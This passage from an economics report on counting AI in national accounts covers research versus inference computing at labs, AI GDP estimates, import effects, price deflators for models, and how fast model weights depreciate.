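| Company and period | Research computing ($ million) | Inference computing ($ million) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
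| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from listing documents, but the Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year. Anthropic's S-1 has newer figures. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

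These shares can't be applied to the whole country, because other companies may do much less research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Suppose the leading labs use 40 percent of American AI computing, and 65 percent of that goes to research. If everyone else uses 40 percent of their computing for research, the national share is 50 percent, as Korinek and McKelvey assume. If everyone else uses only 20 percent, the national share is 38 percent and the 2025 figure falls to $83 billion. An equal split is therefore a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require data on other companies as well as better data on the leading labs.

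The final training runs behind released models account for only a small part of spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of these runs, including post-training, at three companies. They divided the number of calculations needed to train each model by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic efficiency, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They compared each company's total with its spending on research computing.

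| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because it depends on the cost of training one video model, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share is about 12 percent.

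If these shares held across the United States, final runs would have cost between $11 billion and $25 billion in 2025, out of the $110 billion for all research computing. Both amounts could count as investment under the 2025 SNA, but a country that included only final runs in its AI software item would publish a figure between a tenth and a quarter of the full amount. The earlier invented example, in which about a third of the model's budget went to the final run and post-training, probably overstated the share of these final stages.

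Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### What the computing figure leaves out

The $110 billion covers only computing, but a model's cost also includes researchers' pay and payments for data. Staff costs equaled about 34 percent of research computing costs at MiniMax and 39 percent at Zhipu, although both figures include staff who do no research. Adding a third for pay would raise the American figure to about $146 billion. The proportion may be higher at Anthropic. Its revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 imply operating costs of about $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up only about half of that, and the other $8 billion covered sales staff and many other expenses as well as research pay.

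The electricity method also differs from the national accounts in which country it assigns investment to. If a French lab trains a model in a Texas data centre, the electricity method counts the computing as American research, while the national accounts record the computing as an American export and the model as a French asset.

Korinek and McKelvey use their estimates to calculate "AI GDP". They imagine that all AI computing takes place on an island that buys electricity, labour and chips from the human economy and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it buys. Chip purchases don't change this total, because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports.

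| AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research and training computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Total | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey calculate the figure for AI services from the cost of inference computing, not from observed revenue. They multiply that cost by 1.5, based on evidence about companies' profit margins. This has the advantage of including free chatbots, which use computing but bring in no direct sales.

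The $251 billion is in current prices and is not adjusted for improvements in model quality. It is equivalent to less than 1 percent of US GDP, though the two are not strictly comparable because this measure subtracts wages, which ordinary value added includes. Adding wages back gives $262 billion. Much of this is already in official GDP under industries such as data processing and software, so adding it all to the published total would count that part twice.

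### Why do imports shrink the contribution of data centres?

Data centres first enter GDP as investment. A modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including land, buildings, power and cooling, according to Carpinelli and her co-authors at the Bank of Italy. The servers account for about two-thirds of that, or $3 million. If a company imports them, statisticians add $3 million to investment and subtract $3 million as imports, so GDP does not change. Only the remaining $1.5 million can raise American GDP, and only to the extent that the work and materials are domestic.

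American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Imports of these goods rose by 236, 47 and 24 percent, with servers coming largely from Mexico and Vietnam. In the first quarter, investment in information processing equipment and software contributed more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth before subtracting technology imports, and about 0.3 points after subtracting them. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the nine months, the net contributions averaged about a fifth of GDP growth.

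These figures cover ordinary software and computers as well as AI, but exclude data centre buildings. Subtracting all technology imports may also remove too much, because some of the computers that arrived in the first quarter may have gone into warehouses and so been counted as inventories instead of fixed investment. Nvidia designs chips in the United States and has them made in Asia, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that statistics may not fully record the resulting American income as exports. If so, the statistics subtract the price of the imported server without adding back the American part of its value.

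Claims about the AI boom can sound contradictory because some subtract imports and others don't. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated in 2025 that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of that year. Furman's figure is a share of growth in demand before subtracting imports, while the fifth that Carpinelli and colleagues report is a share of GDP growth after subtracting them, so both can be right.

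Data centres also add to GDP once they open and sell computing. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data centre counts as an export. Computing that a lab rents for training counts as investment if statisticians record it as research. A car manufacturer's use of AI in its factories is intermediate consumption.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect the income from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the original investment did. They reason that a rack costing $4.5 million rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at quoted prices, that existing data centres are almost full, and that most AI services probably go to final users. The last assumption is the weakest, because they have no data on it and Korinek and McKelvey take the opposite view, that most AI production is intermediate. If half of all AI computing goes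 to research, and statisticians count it, that half is final spending however the rest is used.

### Are chips counted twice?

The same spending seems to enter the accounts twice, once when a company buys a chip and again when the cost of using the chip is included in the value of a model. The SNA allows this for gross investment because the chip and the model are separate assets. It treats a construction crane the same way, counting both the crane and the buildings it helps put up as investment, even though the buildings' cost includes wear on the crane.

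Suppose a cloud company pays 300 for chips that last three years. Each year it rents them to a lab for 130, which covers 100 of wear, 20 of return on the capital and 10 of electricity. The lab uses them only for training. After the first year, the chips are worth 200 and the model 130, so the two assets are worth 330 together, before any depreciation of the model. No value is counted twice, because the 100 that the chips have lost is now part of the model's cost.

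Adding the full price of the chips to the model's cost while also listing the chips as equipment would be a real double count. The model would then appear to be worth 330 and the two assets together 530, which is 200 too much. Only the use of the chips belongs in the model's cost, as with servers that a lab rents on a long-term contract.

Gross investment figures for chips and models can each be correct but still mislead when added together. Over the three years, gross investment is 300 in chips and 390 in models, or 690 in total. But 300 of the 390 is depreciation of the same chips, so 690 greatly overstates the resources that went into AI. Net investment avoids this by subtracting that depreciation. Adding a year's data centre spending to a year's training costs can mislead in the same way, although both belong in gross investment.

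Korinek and McKelvey count the use of chips but not their purchase, so their AI GDP does not have this problem. But it is still a gross measure, and a large part of the $251 billion pays for chips that are losing value.

Whether a lab rents or owns its chips can also change the recorded value of its models. If the rack that costs $4.5 million lasts five years, it loses $0.9 million in value each year. With a 10 percent return and running costs of $0.2 million, a year's use costs the owner $1.55 million. A lab that rented the same rack at the lowest quoted price would pay $6.6 million, so its model would appear to cost more than four times as much. Large labs negotiate lower prices, so the real gap is probably smaller. But as long as rents are well above the owner's costs, GDP would fall if a lab bought its cloud supplier, even if both carried on exactly as before.

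### Are the models worth what they cost?

Korinek and McKelvey's figures allow a rough comparison of models' costs and income. In 2025, AI services were worth $164 billion and the computing behind them cost $110 billion. Subtracting $11 billion for labour leaves $44 billion in income from models and the software around them. The models in use that year came largely from earlier research, and research computing cost $45 billion in 2024. If those models lost all their value after a year, their income would have roughly covered the research computing, but not the researchers' pay as well.

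This result depends almost entirely on the mark-up of 1.5, which already looks too low for Anthropic. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times what it spent on computing to serve customers, compared with about 1.7 times in the press figures for 2025. If the industry-wide mark-up were 5, the same $110 billion of inference computing would have left more than $400 billion for the owners of models. However, one company's margin during very fast growth is weak evidence about other companies' margins.

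Other evidence suggests that a model could be worth less than it cost. Denain and Wu point out that if most of a lab's research spending goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns this could build a similar model for a fraction of the price. A buyer would then pay little for the original lab's failed experiments, although the sum of costs includes them. The evidence so far is mixed. Companies that copy the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs, which fits MiniMax but not Zhipu.

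## How can better models be told apart from cheaper ones?

American spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold in 2025, but this doesn't show how much more AI the country got for its money. To measure that, statisticians need a deflator that treats a better model at an unchanged price as a fall in price. Their estimate of real growth in AI investment therefore depends on how they measure differences in quality between models.

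### What an index of input costs misses

Statisticians usually use an index of input prices to deflate spending on assets that firms make for their own use. Suppose a lab trains one model a year with the same engineers and the same number of chip-hours, and neither salaries nor computing rents change. The first year's model completes 40 percent of a set of programming tasks. The next year's model, trained with a better method, completes 80 percent. Spending and input prices are the same in both years, so the accounts show no growth in real investment.

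An index of input costs does account for rising pay. If competition for researchers doubles their salaries, the index goes up, so statisticians don't count the extra cost as extra models. The index can also capture progress in chips if statisticians price computing by the amount of calculation instead of by the hour. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing rose 145 percent in 2024 while the amount of computing rose 212 percent, so each dollar bought about 27 percent more computing.

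Better algorithms made a bigger difference than cheaper computing. Korinek and McKelvey adopt an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about 65 percent a year, so the same amount of computing can do almost three times as much training. Combining this with cheaper computing, they find that real investment in training grew 782 percent in 2024, which implies that the price of training a model of constant quality fell 72 percent. Even with good data on chip prices, an index of input costs would have shown a fall of only 21 percent.

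Agencies also use matched-model indices, which compare the price of the same product from one month to the next. The US software deflator combines this method with input costs, according to *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026). Labs usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. If a lab keeps selling its old model at $10 per million tokens and launches one twice as good at the same price, a matched-model index doesn't move, because neither model's price has changed. Coyle and Poquiz find virtually no work in official statistics on measuring quality gains of this kind.

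### The price of the frontier

Bontadini and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a price index for the leading models. They recorded the launch prices of 21 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI released between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and March 2026. For each model they averaged the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which came to $45 for GPT-4. They then divided each average by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

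| Frontier models, March 2023 to March 2026 | Change per year | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | −24.5% | −46.1% to +5.7% |
| Price per token, adjusted for capability | −38.5% | −56.2% to −13.7% |

The intervals are wide because the sample is small and prices fluctuate as labs alternate between mainstream and premium releases. The unadjusted interval includes a price increase.

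The results also depend on which models the economists counted and how they weighted them. They gave six expensive launches a quarter of the normal weight and left out two models. One was DeepSeek R1, which cost $1.37 on the same measure. The economists saw its price as a new entrant's strategy for winning customers, not as part of the established firms' trend. That is a questionable reason to leave it out of a price index, since buyers could switch to R1 whatever DeepSeek's motives were.

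### The price of yesterday's frontier

Korinek and McKelvey's index for running models falls much faster. They sort models into tiers by capability and find the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. They average the month-to-month price changes across the tiers. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its arrival does not count as a price change.

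On this measure, the price of a token falls 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But newer models also write longer answers, with responses to benchmark questions growing about 2.2-fold a year. Adjusting for the extra length reduces the fall to 94 percent a year, or about 16-fold.

The two indices can both be right because they cover different purchases. Bontadini and colleagues track the price of frontier models, whereas Korinek and McKelvey track the current price of matching an earlier frontier model. Suppose this year's best model costs $10. Next year's best model is more capable and also costs $10, while a small new model matches this year's best for 60 cents. A customer who always wants the best model pays the same amount for a better one, but a customer content with this year's quality saves 94 percent.

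*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same divergence in a large dataset on the cost of running benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Answer length also matters for the Bontadini index, which measures the price per token rather than per answer. If the 21 models' answers had also lengthened by a factor of 2.2 a year, the capability-adjusted price of an answer would have risen by about 35 percent a year instead of falling. This calculation is rough, because the growth rate comes from other data and the newer models are better partly because they reason at greater length. Still, the price per token can fall without frontier work getting cheaper.

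### Can a price be divided by a test score?

Dividing a price by a quantity makes sense if the quantity has a true zero. A 2-kilogram bag of rice holds twice as much as a 1-kilogram bag, so a price per kilogram is meaningful. The Epoch index has no true zero. Epoch AI fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of about 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and it could have chosen any other pair of numbers, so a score of 150 does not mean 15 percent more capability than a score of 130.

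The size of the adjustment in the Bontadini index depends partly on where Epoch AI happened to start its scale. If two models with scores of 130 and 150 both cost $10, dividing the price by the score gives a price fall of 13 percent. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same models would score 30 and 50, and the price fall would be 40 percent.

The adjustment looks too large even on the existing scale. To turn an annual fall of 24.5 percent into one of 38.5 percent, scores would have to rise by about 23 percent a year. Bontadini and colleagues report that the index grew by 8 points a year until about April 2024 and by 15 points a year after that. On a scale near 130, annual growth of 6 to 12 percent would give an adjusted fall of only 29 to 32 percent.

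The likely cause is GPT-4's starting score. The reported growth implies a score of about 118, but the price figures in the draft's appendix imply about 86. Some dates also look wrong. The appendix has GPT-5 launching in January 2026, although smaller versions were already on sale in September 2025. Such slips are unsurprising in a preliminary draft, and the authors call the index a proof of concept. One of them, Haskel (2026), sums up the result in *Our AI work* as quality-adjusted falls of 30 percent, which is close to the recalculated figure.

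### Letting buyers value capability

A hedonic index works even when capability scores have no true zero, because it doesn't divide by them. Statisticians use regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, then calculate how prices changed for a given level of capability. Suppose a model one step higher on a capability scale normally costs 75 percent more. If the average model moves up one step in a year and its price stays the same, the price of constant capability has fallen by 43 percent, because 1 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.57. Adding 100 to every score would not change this result, because the calculation uses only the differences between scores.

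Bontadini and colleagues doubted that hedonic methods would work for AI, because these methods need a stable set of product characteristics and AI progress often comes in jumps. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) avoided this problem by using 4,605 benchmark results to estimate a single capability score for each model. It then matched the scores to list prices collected from archived web pages.

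From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a confidence interval of 10 to 59 percent. Matched-model indices fell by 7 percent a year over the same period. The average list price rose slightly, so all of the hedonic fall came from better models. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the data. DeepSeek R1, which Bontadini and colleagues left out, accounted for about a third of the February fall. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, so the annual rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

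The distances between models are uncertain, however, and estimates of price change can differ widely even when the ranking of models is nearly the same. Six of the benchmarks that Zhu used to link older and newer models showed signs that their questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking almost unchanged but cut the annual fall in prices from 59 percent to 32 percent in the version of the index that takes capability scores at face value. In Zhu's main version, the fall went from 40 percent to 29 percent, a change within the margin of error.

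Zhu's data show slower price falls than the 94 percent figure. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell by 37 percent a year, and among those in the top quarter it fell by 57 percent. This suggests that the price of older capability was falling more slowly by 2025 and 2026, though Zhu's thresholds are broader than Korinek and McKelvey's tiers. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) also estimates slower falls, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models (47 percent a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (36 percent a year).

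Prices may have fallen faster than most of these indices show, because most ignore how much people use each model. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that weighting by usage increased the annual fall from 86 percent to 95 percent. The sample is small and covers one marketplace, but it suggests that customers were moving towards models that offered more for the money.

Prices per completed task would be more useful than prices per token, especially for AI agents that do long jobs. Zhu could not establish whether prices per task had fallen, mainly because the data on how many tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. An Epoch AI study that Zhu cites found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year, but Zhu's data covered too few of the cheapest models to test this. A statistical agency could resolve much of the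 uncertainty by running the same tasks every month and recording what they cost.

### Which deflator suits a trained model?

Suppose a lab spends 100 on training in each of two years. The table shows the second year's spending at the first year's prices under each measure. The measures cover different periods, so the table shows how much the choice of measure matters, not what happened in a particular year.

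| Deflator | Annual price fall | Real investment in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Input costs, with pay and computing rents unchanged | 0% | 100 |
| Matched models (Zhu) | 7% | 108 |
| Frontier price adjusted for capability (Bontadini and colleagues) | 38.5% | 163 |
| Hedonic index (Zhu) | 40% | 167 |
| Cost of training to a fixed standard (Korinek and McKelvey) | 72% | 360 |
| Cheapest model at a fixed capability (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | about 1,600 |

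Only the input-cost and training measures concern the cost of making a model. The others follow the price of running one, which can move differently. A developer can make a model that costs less to run by training a small one for much longer than usual, or by training it to imitate a larger one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cutting the computing needed to run a model tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training computing. The price of each answer then falls because the developer has invested more in the model. Deflating that investment by the price of answers would count the extra spending as a fall in the cost of making models.

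Raw running prices also reflect cheaper chips and stronger competition, and they fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. *Efficiency vs Capability* tries to isolate the part of this fall that comes from algorithms by using open-weight models, which many suppliers compete to offer, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement is about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. This is close to the rate that Korinek and McKelvey use for training.

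The cost of training to a fixed standard therefore seems the best available deflator for investment in models. But an annual fall of about 70 percent would be far larger than those agencies normally publish. Korinek and McKelvey note that even 20 to 30 percent a year is exceptional for fast-moving products such as semiconductors. A cautious agency could start by publishing a range of estimates in a satellite account and showing how each choice of benchmark affects it.

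### Did real AI output grow 27-fold in a year?

Korinek and McKelvey also apply their deflators to AI GDP, their measure of the AI sector's net output. It grew by about 145 percent a year in current prices. In real terms, it grew by 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025, or about 27-fold each year.

At 2023 prices, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure doesn't measure the sector's economic size. Using 2025 prices instead gives the same growth but values the sector's 2023 output at only about $0.3 billion. When relative prices change this fast, the dollar level of real output means very little, although its growth rate can still be informative.

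Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024, which they call an upper bound. The figure depends heavily on which year's prices are used, as a rough calculation shows. AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of US GDP in 2023 and 0.35 percent in 2024. At 2023 prices, a 27-fold increase adds 26 × 0.15, or 3.9 percent, to GDP. At 2024 prices, nearly all of that year's 0.35 percent is new, so the increase adds only about 0.34 percent. The standard US method takes the geometric average of the two growth factors, which gives about 2.1 percent.

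Benchmark gains may also overstate what buyers get. A bank whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours gains almost nothing when a new model becomes better at olympiad mathematics. But a small improvement in reliability might let a firm give a model a whole job that the firm previously had to check. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

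The result depends heavily on the deflator. If prices had fallen by 38.5 percent a year, the same growth in spending would imply real growth of about 300 percent instead of 2,600 percent. AI output is growing very fast by either figure, but 2,600 percent is better read as growth in what the models could do on tests than as growth in the value people got from them.

### What does it cost to use a model for a year?

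The price of an asset also determines its user cost, which is what an owner must earn from it in a year to break even. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, keep this yearly price separate from the price of buying the asset. Suppose a firm buys a model for 100, uses it for a year and could then sell it. The firm bears three costs:

- **Return.** The 100 could have earned a real return of 5 percent elsewhere, which is 5.
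- **Depreciation.** The model loses 30 percent of its value through ageing, which is 30.
- **Price fall.** The price of a new model of the same quality falls by 38.5 percent relative to other prices, which is 38.5.

The usual formula adds them up:

user cost = price × (real return + depreciation rate + rate of price fall)

This gives 100 × (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.385) = 73.5, so the model must earn back nearly three-quarters of its price in the first year. Without the fall in price, the figure would be 35.

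The sum is accurate only when the changes are small. Here the price fall applies to the 70 percent of the model that remains, so at the end of the year the firm could sell it for 100 × 0.70 × 0.615 = 43. Its loss is 57, and adding the return of 5 gives a user cost of 62. If the 30 percent already includes obsolescence caused by better models, part of the price fall is counted twice.

The equation in the 2026 draft has the wrong sign. Bontadini and colleagues define the price term as the rate at which the price falls, but then subtract it. With the numbers above, the user cost would be 5 + 30 − 38.5 = −3.5, so a firm would make money by owning an asset that was rapidly losing value, even if the firm never used it. Substituting their definition into the standard formula in the draft's footnote gives a plus sign, so the minus sign is probably a slip. The draft's price indices don't depend on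 it.

When the price of AI models falls, each year's use costs a larger share of the purchase price, because the owner expects the model to lose more value. But the purchase price is also lower. A model of the same quality costs 61.5 a year later, and by the usual formula a year's use of it costs 61.5 × 0.735, or 45.

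## How fast do model weights lose value?

Model weights do not wear out, so they lose value only through obsolescence. How fast they lose it depends mostly on what other developers release, because the owner of a model earns less from it once customers can switch to a better one.

Statisticians need a yearly depreciation rate to turn training costs into a stock of model capital. An obvious candidate is the rate for software, which in the United States is 33 percent for programs that firms write for themselves. Recent evidence suggests that this rate is much too low for a single version of a model, though perhaps not for the knowledge a lab gains by making it.

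### Service life, efficiency and value

An asset's service life is the time its owner keeps it in use. Its efficiency is how much work it does at a given age, and its value is what a buyer would pay for all the income still to come. Suppose a machine does work worth 100 a year for four years and then breaks down. Its efficiency stays the same until it breaks down, but after one year a buyer would get only three more years of work. Without interest, the machine's value falls from 400 to 300 in that first year. This fall in value is depreciation, and here it is 25 percent.

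Weights keep their technical efficiency forever, but the income from them shrinks. Suppose a model earns 100 in its first year and its income then falls by 60 percent every year, to 40, 16 and so on. Again ignoring interest, its future income adds up to 167 at the start and 67 a year later, so its value has also fallen by 60 percent. Whenever income falls by a constant percentage, value falls by the same percentage. Economists call this pattern geometric depreciation, and they can use it to estimate depreciation from an asset's income when nobody sells the asset.

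If depreciation is geometric, the perpetual inventory method needs only one yearly depreciation rate. At 70 percent, a dollar spent three years ago adds 3 cents to today's capital stock, compared with 30 cents at 33 percent.

Only expected losses count as depreciation. Poquiz (2024) explains in *Measuring the depreciation of intangibles using Search Volume Data* that the 2008 SNA records unexpected losses, such as damage from a natural disaster, separately as other changes in the volume of assets. These losses lower national wealth but not net domestic product. A lab may not foresee a particular rival model, but it can expect rivals to release models, so most of the loss on weights belongs in depreciation. If a court suddenly ordered a lab to withdraw a model, the loss would fit better under other changes in volume.

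### How can the same loss be counted twice?

Suppose a lab spends 100 to make a model, and a year later better methods let anyone make an equally good one for 30. The old model is then worth 30, because nobody would pay more for it than for a new equivalent. Statisticians can record the loss of 70 in two ways.

Suppose a model cost 100 to build, and one of the same quality now costs 30. If statisticians use a deflator that tracks the cost of a model of constant quality, it falls by 70 percent. The old model still counts as one unit of capital, but the price of a unit is now 30. If the deflator instead tracks salaries and computing rents, and these have not changed, the price of a unit is still 100, and statisticians must apply a depreciation rate of 70 percent to bring the value down to 30. Either method gives the right value, but using both counts the same decline twice and gives 100 × 0.3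 × 0.3 = 9.

The user cost formula of Bontadini and colleagues can also count obsolescence twice. It gives the right cost only if the depreciation rate leaves out any obsolescence that the price term already covers. An agency therefore can't choose a depreciation rate for models until it has chosen a deflator.

### Where do the official rates come from?

BEA prefers to estimate depreciation from the resale prices of used assets. Many of its rates are based on work by the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, who had extensive data on tractors, trucks, construction and metalworking machinery, and some kinds of building. For equipment without such data, they derived the average rule mentioned earlier, a depreciation rate of 1.65 divided by the service life.

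Software did not count as an asset when Hulten and Wykoff did this work, and BEA found no later studies of how it depreciates. The agency therefore applied the average rule for equipment and set the service lives "judgmentally" in 1999. Prepackaged software was given three years, which implies a depreciation rate of 55 percent, and programs that firms commission or write for themselves were given five years, which implies 33 percent. If BEA classed a lab's model as software, its depreciation rate would depend on a 1990s judgement about how long ordinary programs last and on the average depreciation pattern of equipment.

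Poquiz reports that BEA made this judgement after looking at how spending on software moved with spending on computers, anecdotes about how long firms kept programs, the service lives used in tax law and an informal survey of businesses. Canada uses the same rates as the United States. France, Germany, Italy and Britain each use a single rate for all software, with rates between 24 and 36 percent. Britain's service lives originally came from surveys of firms.

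Surveys like these ask firms how long they keep the programs they use, which is weak evidence of how long the original earns money for its developer. A bank may replace its copy of an office program after five years while the developer keeps selling the program for decades. Model weights are an original in this sense, since the lab keeps them and sells their output.

Poquiz tried to measure the depreciation of software originals directly by tracking how quickly Google searches for their titles declined. The estimated rates were 13.4 to 19.4 percent a year, slower than the rates most statistical agencies use, although searches fell faster for recently released titles than for older ones. The method suits products with well-known names. But if a title covers many successive versions, as Microsoft Office does, searches reflect the life of the whole product line rather than that of a single version.

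BEA's depreciation rates for business research range from 10 to 40 percent a year, depending on the industry. They draw on estimates by the economists Wendy Li and Bronwyn Hall, who modelled how research contributes to a firm's profits and inferred how quickly that contribution fades. This is a better basis than the one used for software, because it concerns the owner's income rather than how long someone keeps a program. But each rate covers all of an industry's research, which for an AI lab would include failed experiments, lasting discoveries and models that customers abandon within months.

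### How quickly do customers leave a model?

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) published the first depreciation estimates for models themselves in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They used archived web pages to reconstruct weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. They treated each version of a model as a separate asset because its weights stay the same after release. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying the tokens it processed by its list price, then tracked its share of the marketplace's total revenue.

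New versions usually gain customers for a few weeks, so the economists measured the decline in revenue share from the fifth week. They followed 176 versions, including 62 frontier versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability when they appeared. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. After a year it had about 4 percent of its starting share left, which implies an annual depreciation rate of 96 percent.

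Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme case. In early 2025 it accounted for more than 80 percent of paid revenue on the marketplace. Anthropic released the model's successor in late February, and several rivals released comparable models in the same weeks. Within four weeks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost three-quarters of its share, although its price never changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined more gradually, from a peak of 18 percent to less than 1 percent a year after launch.

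Developers keep offering versions long after most customers have left. The median version is 11 months old when its developer announces its retirement, and by then it has a fortieth of its peak share. The developer stops serving it at 16 months. The SNA requires a fixed asset to be used for more than a year, so the median version narrowly qualifies, even though it loses nearly all its share in its first year.

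A retirement date is therefore a poor guide to depreciation. If statisticians spread a model's cost evenly over 16 months, they would write off 75 percent in the first year and leave 25 percent, six times the amount suggested by the revenue share. BEA's usual rule would not work, because dividing 1.65 by a life of 1.33 years gives an annual depreciation rate of 124 percent.

#### Who takes the lost share?

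Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the loss to newer versions from other developers. They attribute between a tenth and a third to the developer's own newer versions, depending on how readily customers treat one developer's models as substitutes. The share attributed to other developers falls to about two-thirds if a frontier version is defined as one in the top tenth of versions released in the same week.

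Timing alone could not show that rival releases caused versions to lose share. A version's share fell by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, but it also fell by about 21 percent in periods without one. The four leading versions that the economists examined closely each faced between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases over their lives, which left few such periods for comparison. The economists instead attributed the losses to rivals by looking at which versions gained the share that others lost.

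An old version typically loses customers while its price stays the same. Developers changed list prices in only 3.5 percent of the weeks observed, and increases on heavily used versions were as common as cuts. Open-weight models draw some customers away because anyone can offer them at little more than the cost of running them. In Zhang and colleagues' estimated demand model, a proprietary version would keep losing share to improving open-weight models even if every proprietary developer stopped making progress.

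The same model links depreciation to the pace of progress. It measures capability in standard deviations across the AI models on sale, and an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 15. If the alternatives improve by 1.17 standard deviations in a year, a version with a small share keeps about 4 percent of that share, close to what the economists observed. If progress were half as fast, the version would keep about 20 percent. A depreciation rate measured in 2026 could therefore be badly wrong a few years later, but BEA has kept the same service lives for software for long periods.

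### Is 96 percent the right rate?

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably switch sooner than most users. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, and these companies may take months to test a replacement. The data also leave out developers' own chatbots, but developers often move all their chatbot users to a new version on the day of release, which would make depreciation at least as fast as on OpenRouter.

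How quickly a model loses share also depends heavily on the type of work. A frontier version loses half its share of programming work in about nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, but its share of translation does not decline. Programming accounts for about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies. A country whose firms used AI mainly for translation might need a much lower depreciation rate.

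More fundamentally, a falling share need not mean falling income. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8 percent less than at the start. But Zhang and colleagues note that the marketplace grew faster than the largest developers did. If it had grown only as fast as they did, income would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

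National accounts separate these effects by comparing old and new assets on the same date. If a year-old version earns 10 million a month and a new one earns 250 million, the difference counts as depreciation, even if the old version also earned 10 million when it was new. If growing demand raises what all models earn, the increase counts as a gain from holding the asset. This justifies using shares, but it means that a model can be recorded as having depreciated by 96 percent when its owner has lost hardly any income.

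The 96 percent is also a rate per version, whereas the perpetual inventory method applies its rate to dollars of investment. Suppose last year's version cost 100 to develop and now earns 20 a month, while this year's cost 300 and earns 60. The old version earns a third as much as the new one, but the same amount per dollar spent on it, which shows no depreciation. If new versions cost 2.4 times as much as those of a year earlier, in line with the growth in research computing, and start with similar shares, the 4 percent that a version retains becomes about 10 percent per dollar, and the depreciation rate would be about 90 percent.

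The deflator may already account for part of the remaining loss. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of using a model of constant quality fell by 71 percent a year. If an agency's deflator for new models fell that fast, a depreciation rate of 86 percent would bring the total loss to 96 percent, because the model would keep only 0.29 × 0.14, or about 4 percent, of its value.

None of these corrections brings the rate close to 33 percent. The software rate is clearly too low for a single version of a frontier model sold to customers who can easily switch.

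### How long does a model take to repay its cost?

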